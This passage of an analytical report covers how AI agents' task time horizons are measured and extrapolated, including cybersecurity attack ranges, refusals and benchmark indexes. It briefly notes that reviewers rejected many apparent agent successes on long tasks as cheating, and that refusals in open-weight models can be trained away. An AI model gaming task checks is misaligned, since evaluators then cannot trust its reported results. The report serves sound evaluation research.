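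Neither study found the security horizon doubling every two months, but combining their results would imply that rate, with 32-fold growth between o4-mini (released in April 2025) and Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). At the recent growth rate Lyptus found, the best models of April 2025 would have had a horizon of somewhat under an hour, several times the six minutes Peters found. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from differences in the human times and agent limits the studies used.

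GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its limit from two million to ten million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6's horizon was 3.2 hours on Lyptus's cybersecurity tasks and 12 hours on METR's suite. METR has given agents as many as 32 million tokens, so the comparison can't show whether the model is weaker at security.

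AISI has the most carefully timed series. Its "narrow" suite tests separate skills, such as breaking into websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses experts' measured times for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the others. It reports the 80% horizon and limits each AI attempt to 2.5 million tokens.

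| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Mostly estimates made with an AI model's help | Estimates that ten professionals helped to calibrate | Timed attempts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 actions on contest tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Recent doubling time | 5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |

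AISI estimated in November 2025 that the security horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for models released since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software over a similar period, using METR's data.

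Horizon lengths are harder to compare than growth rates, but they don't look far apart. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon in security at 16 minutes. On METR's first suite, the same model had a 50% horizon of just under two hours. The 80% horizons on that suite were typically about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which suggests a little over 20 minutes for this model. AISI's token limit could easily account for the difference.

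Two newer models then did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The narrow suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, but the limit lowers recent models' results the most because they gain the most from extra tokens. AISI says it can't tell yet whether these two results are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

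For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI didn't calculate horizons from the ranges because it had only two at the time. The token budget also affects results on the ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computation an agent may use, with no sign of levelling off.

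The ranges had no active defenders and their networks were small, so success on them doesn't mean an agent could break into a well-protected company. The ranges are also becoming easy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which contains no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning to organisations the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

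Security contests are losing their value as a test even sooner. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people had eight hours and help from the chatbots of August 2025. Most novices failed the harder challenges, and even participants with some security background struggled with them. RAND found that by 2026 someone with no security expertise could solve all of them with an agent. If contests make up most of the security tasks in a mixed suite, strong agents will soon score about the same on them, and differences in those agents' overall scores will come from the other fields.

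### Refusals and filters

A model may be able to carry out an attack but refuse to. Developers train many models to refuse requests that look criminal, and some add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Unless an evaluator steps in, an agent that refuses or is blocked scores zero, the same as one that tried and failed.

If an agent refuses a share *r* of its runs and would succeed in a share *p* of the others, the evaluator sees a success rate of

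(1 − *r*) × *p*

An agent that could solve 80% of two-hour security tasks but refuses a quarter of the time solves only 60%. If it refuses more than half the time, its success rate stays below 50% at every task length, so it has no 50% time horizon in security.

In a mixed suite, refusals can raise or lower the measured 50% horizon. Refusing a task the agent would have failed has no effect, but refusing an easy one flattens the fitted curve. A model that refuses some easy tasks could therefore get a longer 50% horizon than an identical model that never refuses, as in Barry's test with Opus 4.6.

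Refusals can also distort a trend. If developers add stricter safeguards as their models become more dangerous, the measured security horizon grows more slowly than the underlying ability. Evaluators can partly correct for this by reading the transcripts and counting refusals separately, by testing the same skill in a harmless setting, as METR prefers, or by asking the developer for a version without filters. They would use the unfiltered version to measure what the model can do and the public version to measure what customers can get out of it.

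Users can get an open-weight model to do most of what it is capable of, because anyone who downloads it can remove the filters and train away the refusals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of one such model, Kimi K3, by AISI and its American counterpart. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Because Kimi K3 attempted the attacks, its lower results probably reflect weaker ability more than its safeguards.

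A model can also do badly on security tasks because its developer left security out of its training. The low score would then be correct, because the model would have no hidden skill for different filters or wording to reveal.

### Equal ability, unequal difficulty

Exam designers use the term *differential item functioning* when a question is harder for one group of people than for another group of equal ability. A maths problem about cricket scores might be an example, if pupils who have never watched a match find it harder than pupils who are just as good at maths but know the game. The term doesn't apply if the problem is equally hard for both groups, or if the first group does worse only because it is worse at maths.

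In the notation of item response theory, with ability η, difficulty α and slope β, the two groups have different log-odds of success on the same question:

first group: β(η − α)  second group: β(η − α − δ)

The term δ is the additional difficulty for the second group. A statistician looks for it by sorting the test-takers into bands with similar total scores and comparing the two groups within each band.

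With agents, the groups might be the models of two developers, one of which trains heavily on security. Suppose that among agents with the same overall score, the first developer's models solve a certain two-hour security task 75% of the time, and the second developer's 50%. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so they differ by a factor of three. At a slope of 0.6, that equals

log 3 / 0.6 ≈ 1.8 doublings

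of human time. The task is as hard for the second developer's models as a seven-hour task of the same kind is for the first developer's. METR's formula gives it a length of two hours for both.

An exam board that finds such a question usually drops it, or gives it a separate difficulty for each group and relies on the other questions to keep the scores comparable. Neither remedy works well if most of the tasks in a field are affected. Dropping the affected cybersecurity tasks, for example, would remove most of that field from the suite, but if they stay, the total score is no longer a fair basis for matching agents by ability. It would then be better to report a separate ability estimate for each field.

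Exam boards also have thousands of candidates, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data covers 26 models, many of them from the same few companies and built on one another. Only a very large difference would be detectable in so small a group, so not finding one would be weak evidence that METR's security and machine-learning tasks are equally fair to every model.

### METR's comparison across fields

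METR's widest comparison, from July 2025, used published scores rather than new tests. METR chose nine benchmarks for which it could find scores and make some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and fitted its logistic formula to the data.

Where a benchmark had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon at which the formula gives that percentage. This assumption can greatly affect the estimated horizon. For example, if an agent scores 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, its horizon is about 2 hours 25 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but about four and a half hours if the slope is 0.3.

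METR also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and lengthened the human times for tasks that people often fail, two adjustments that its main method doesn't include. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR divided the recorded times by 0.72, which makes them about 39% longer.

The horizons for science questions, competition maths and programming ranged from 50 to a little over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group. The desktop and web horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, which put them about two years behind. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so agents may have failed there for reasons largely unrelated to task length. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, grew much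 more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

The method did not work for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips of under two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gradual decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a person can skip through an hour of video in much less than an hour, and a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps than one about a short clip. METR advises reporting just the percentage in such cases.

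As a check, METR recalculated the horizons on its own suite from overall scores alone. The results were within a factor of two of the original figures, and usually within 25%. This method can show a fortyfold gap between programming and desktop work, but it is too rough to detect the smaller differences likely between software, security and machine-learning research. METR did not look for those differences in this study, because it treated its suite as a single field. Its list of possible next experiments included CVE-Bench, one of the two benchmarks that Peters later proposed adding.

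Desktop work was almost the only field with very short horizons in METR's study, so the study can't show whether such fields usually catch up or stay behind. METR expects the date when AI can automate AI research to depend on whichever necessary skills improve last, but an average across fields can rise for years while those skills barely improve.

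## Reading a trend from the results

METR looks for a trend by plotting each model's time horizon against its release date, defined as the day the developer first announced the model. Horizons on the first suite range from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so METR plots their logarithms, which makes steady doubling appear as a straight line.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues fit a line that can be written as

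log<sub>2</sub> *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date in days)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. They use ordinary least squares, which chooses *a* and *b* so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. It came to 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows 3.4-fold each year.

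Comparing only the first and last models gives a rough check on the regression's doubling time. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and o3 in April 2025, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold. That is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 193 days. The regression gives a longer doubling time because it uses all the models, and o3 is well above the fitted line.

Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by fitting a new line in each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds. The doubling time varied by only about 19% either way, although a single model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two. An easy selection of tasks lengthens almost every horizon by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizons.

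The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons, but the horizons span almost 12 doublings, so even large departures from the line are small by comparison. With an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.96, a typical model's horizon could be above or below the line by a factor of about 1.6, which puts the model four or five months ahead of or behind the trend.

There were also signs in 2025 that growth had sped up. If the long-run trend had continued, o3 would have had only about a 0.6% chance of landing as far above it as it did. But Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they had little confidence in a trend based on those alone. They suggest that developers may have sped up growth by training models to act as agents, rewarding them for completing tasks. Such training could keep growth high for years or give a one-time boost that ends when the easy gains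 run out.

### What changed when METR enlarged the suite

The enlarged suite works as a natural experiment, because METR changed the tasks while the models stayed the same. METR reports these changes:

| | First suite | Enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
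| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

The older models have shorter horizons on the enlarged suite than on the first, and the newer models have longer ones, so the trend is steeper. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its horizon was 16 times as long as that model's on the first suite, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 59 times as long on the enlarged suite, a doubling every 3.6 months.

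METR suspects that the distribution of difficulty is slightly different, which could have this effect. If the new five-minute tasks are harder for agents than the old ones and the new four-hour tasks are easier, weak agents get shorter horizons and strong agents get longer ones. Growth then looks faster even if the human time for every task is accurate. METR attributes only a small part of the changes to its new evaluation platform.

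It also notes that the new doubling time of 131 days is only just within the first suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval is supposed to show how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but 102 of the original 170 tasks carried over unchanged. METR also fitted the second trend to fewer models, which may explain part of the shift. Even so, the experiment suggests that the choice of tasks affects recent doubling times more than the interval implies.

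The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the old and new estimates share their three earliest data points. METR reran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR therefore combined the old horizons for these three models with new horizons for later ones. The combined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the first suite's. But points far from the average date have the most influence on a regression's slope, and the three earliest models have the same horizons in both series. A straight line also fits the combined series slightly less well than the old one.

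Correcting the fitting mistake in March 2026 made little difference to this trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

The choice of starting year matters much more. Kwa and colleagues use a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone for AI that could have large economic effects. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about five doublings short of it. The table extends each trend from that model:

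| Trend used | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making this choice in a forecast. In January she calculated that the long-run rate would take the best model to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated, and thought there was a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works there, already considered her forecast much too conservative.

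### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An agent with horizon *h* reaches a target horizon *H* after

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H* / *h*)

where *D* is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues use o1 as an example, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. The one-month mark is eight doublings away, so the trend reaches it after 4.8 years.

If every horizon is really half as long as measured, the trend needs one more doubling, which delays the one-month mark by 0.6 years. Even a tenfold overestimate of every horizon would add only 3.3 doublings, or about two years, whereas a doubling time twice as long as measured would add 4.8 years. METR can therefore make a useful forecast while being quite unsure how long today's horizons are, provided that the error is about the same for all models.

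ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this with the human times. Accounting for failed attempts, which METR discards, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people doing the same task changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about five months.

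An error that depends on task length can change the slope of the trend line, as happened with the annotators' times for SWE-bench Verified. ErnestScribbler identifies a similar risk that public data cannot rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the baseliners who did the easy ones would have. The longest human times would then be too short, which would make the newest models' horizons too short as well, and the real trend would be steeper than METR's.

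The slope of the trend line can also change if METR treats old and new models differently. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get good results, and made at most minor changes to the setup for the other models. If evaluators get better at setting up agents over time, part of the measured growth comes from their better setups. Developers could also add to the measured growth by training each generation of models on tasks more like METR's.

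The scoring method can also change the slope of the trend. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of counting only passes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. Longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores, so partial credit helps strong models most. The researchers think partial credit probably exaggerates the growth rate.

Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, even a perfectly straight line on METR's graph would not mean that agents improved at a constant rate. This matters most for the trend since 2023, which starts with the GPT-4 models.

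### Four curves through the same points

METR draws a straight line because the early evidence supported it. Kwa and colleagues also tried a horizon that gains a fixed number of minutes each year and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, but both fitted the data badly. They did not try more complicated curves because they had data on only 12 models. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling. Until growth starts to slow, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the level at which such a curve is predicted to flatten.

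The item-response analysis that set off the dispute over 80% horizons considered milder alternatives. It described each model's ability as a smooth function of release date, plus a random amount by which the model was ahead or behind, and tried four shapes for the function:

| Shape of the ability trend | What happens to the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Doubles at regular intervals |
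| Quadratic | Doubles faster and faster |
| Power law | Can speed up or slow down (it sped up when fitted) |
| Saturating curve | Levels off |

All four curves fitted the enlarged suite's results about equally well. Their predicted success rates had the same average squared error, 0.067, and they predicted omitted data almost equally well. But in their forecasts, the saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three always did eventually.

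A simplified example shows how curves can agree on the past and disagree about the future. Suppose the best agent has a horizon of four hours, the next doubling will take four months, and a working year has 2,000 hours:

| Each doubling takes | Last three doublings took | Time to one month | Time to 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 15 months | 17 months | 2.7 years |
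| The same time | 12 months | 22 months | 5.3 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | 10 months | 27 months | 12 years |

The values for the past in the second column differ by only a few months, about as much as individual models differ from the trend. The forecasts for a one-month horizon are also fairly close. But the forecasts for a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, differ by a factor of more than four. In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

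Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the older models poorly. He expected the straight line and a power law that speeds up slightly to fit the whole period best. The analyst then added the older models and found that the four curves still fit about equally well. With the earlier data included, growth became faster around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the four smooth curves reproduced that change well.

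METR's older data help distinguish between very different growth patterns, such as linear and exponential, but they don't settle whether growth is now exponential, somewhat faster, or about to slow. Only three of the models in METR's trend predate 2023, and the analysis allows each model to fall somewhat above or below the trend curve, which hides small differences in the curve's shape.

Kwa and colleagues also give reasons outside the data to expect the trend to change. Limits on computing power could slow it, while AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. An AI able to do everything an expert can would have an infinite horizon, so if developers ever build one, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then.

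### Where the suite runs out

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if its suite includes tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite take 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Suppose those five tasks each took 20 hours, and METR calculated the horizon from them alone, with a slope of 0.6:

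| Tasks solved | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 12.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 32 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 99 hours |
| 5 of 5 | Infinite |

The shorter tasks make the estimate more stable, but the longest ones still influence it heavily. The human times for these long tasks are also mostly estimates, and cheating makes the results less reliable. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was already wide enough to include both an ordinary improvement on Opus 4.5 and a very large one.

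A ceiling also makes it harder to tell whether the trend is speeding up. If METR plotted Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours and its true horizon were longer, the trend line would be too flat. Using an estimate extrapolated past the longest tasks could make the line much too steep. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

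Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, four months of growth would give a horizon of about ten hours at 131 days per doubling, and nearly 14 hours at 89 days. Both are within the interval for Mythos Preview, so its result is consistent with either trend continuing, as well as with faster growth. Commentators nevertheless took the result as a break in the trend.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that the suite runs out of hard enough tasks only because METR measures horizons at 50% success, and that models still have plenty of room to improve at 80%. He is right, but at recent rates of progress, switching to 80% would help for less than a year. According to Metavert, models with 50% horizons of 16 hours or more have 80% horizons of three to four hours, only about two doublings below 16 hours.

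### Measuring longer tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that METR needs much longer tasks to keep using the method. At HCAST's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, timing one person's attempt at a one-month task would cost about $8,000 to $17,000 before bonuses. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, and many of the attempts would probably fail. Each attempt would also take a month of full-time work, and the best models' horizon might grow by a fifth or more in that time.

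METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the suite partly by estimating how long tasks take people. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as estimated to take people far longer than the originals. Estimating lets a suite grow quickly, but METR's tests found that estimated times were often wrong by a factor of two or more. If the estimates for week-long tasks are too long on average, the newest models will look better than they are and the trend will be too steep.

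The update's open-ended tasks include designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people at the scoring. These tasks test something different from the rest of the suite, so METR cannot simply treat them as the longest tasks on the old scale. An agent might complete month-long programming projects but fail at an hour-long task that involves choosing research questions.

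Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These second-hand claims can be checked against the earlier data. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it is 7.5 times that of Opus 4.5, which came out a little over nine months earlier. That implies a doubling about every 3.2 months, though the two horizons come from different suites. The change from 170 to 228 tasks showed that new tasks can alter the growth rate by a fifth even when most of the old ones remain.

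Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing their diagnostic plots alongside the horizons whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks. The plots would show whether a 100-hour task is harder for agents than a 20-hour one. If difficulty levels off beyond a day's work, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models.

METR is also looking for measures that don't require a fixed suite, such as using transcripts of agents' work to estimate how much time they save. Others use data from inside AI companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

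### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way around the ceiling is to combine benchmarks and keep adding harder ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the scores alone.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 30% on its replacement. Its log-odds are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so if both tests have a slope of 1, the new test is about three units harder. If a second model scores 60% on the new test, its log-odds are 0.4, which makes it about 1.25 units more capable than the first. Epoch can then place both models on the same scale as older models tested only on the old test. With enough overlapping results, the index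 can span years of progress even though no single benchmark does.

The links depend on the assumption that one ability explains all the scores. If a developer trains a model heavily on the kind of question in the new test, the calculation can overestimate the model's general ability or make the new test look easier than it is.

Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the ECI therefore sped up in 2024 and then stayed fairly steady, without the further acceleration that some people saw in METR's chart. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview was not far off the ECI trend, either.

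A study of Anthropic's models gives a different picture of the period since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent more than two months examining the company's internal data. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, identifies the index as the ECI. He argues that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, but that including Anthropic's unreleased models makes continuing acceleration more likely. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison.

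A ratio such as 1.9 makes sense only if every point represents the same amount of improvement. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, so we can say that one day warmed up twice as fast as another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like these. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

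The ECI's points are equal only in that each one changes the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% is one unit, and so is going from 95% to 98%. These gains need not matter equally to a company or a safety researcher. METR's scale has the same problem, since its graph is a straight line when the axis shows the logarithm of minutes but curves sharply upward when it shows minutes. Readers at least know what an hour is, but they can't tell from "14 points a year" what a model can newly do.

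Forecasters sometimes convert ECI scores into time horizons. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Between those models, METR's time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the first suite and 5.9 times on the enlarged one, so each doubling corresponds to 5.2 or 4.1 ECI points. At the index's recent growth of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 135 or 106 days, which is close to METR's doubling time.

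The same conversion gives GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 167, a horizon of between 22 and 64 hours. A working week is in the middle of that range, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the conversion rate comes from METR's horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is not independent either, because it takes its figures directly from METR.

The ECI's acceleration in 2024 is better evidence. The index doesn't depend on how long METR's human baseliners took or on which 73 tasks METR added in January 2026, so neither can have caused its acceleration. When both measures show growth speeding up at around the same time, the speed-up is less likely to come from a quirk of METR's suite.

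But the two measures cover many of the same models from the same few companies, and both rely mainly on problems with answers that are easy to check. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models by rewarding them for solving such problems. If this training raises benchmark scores more than ability in other work, it would make both trends steeper at once. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that models have been improving faster at checkable tasks, but weak evidence that other abilities have accelerated too.
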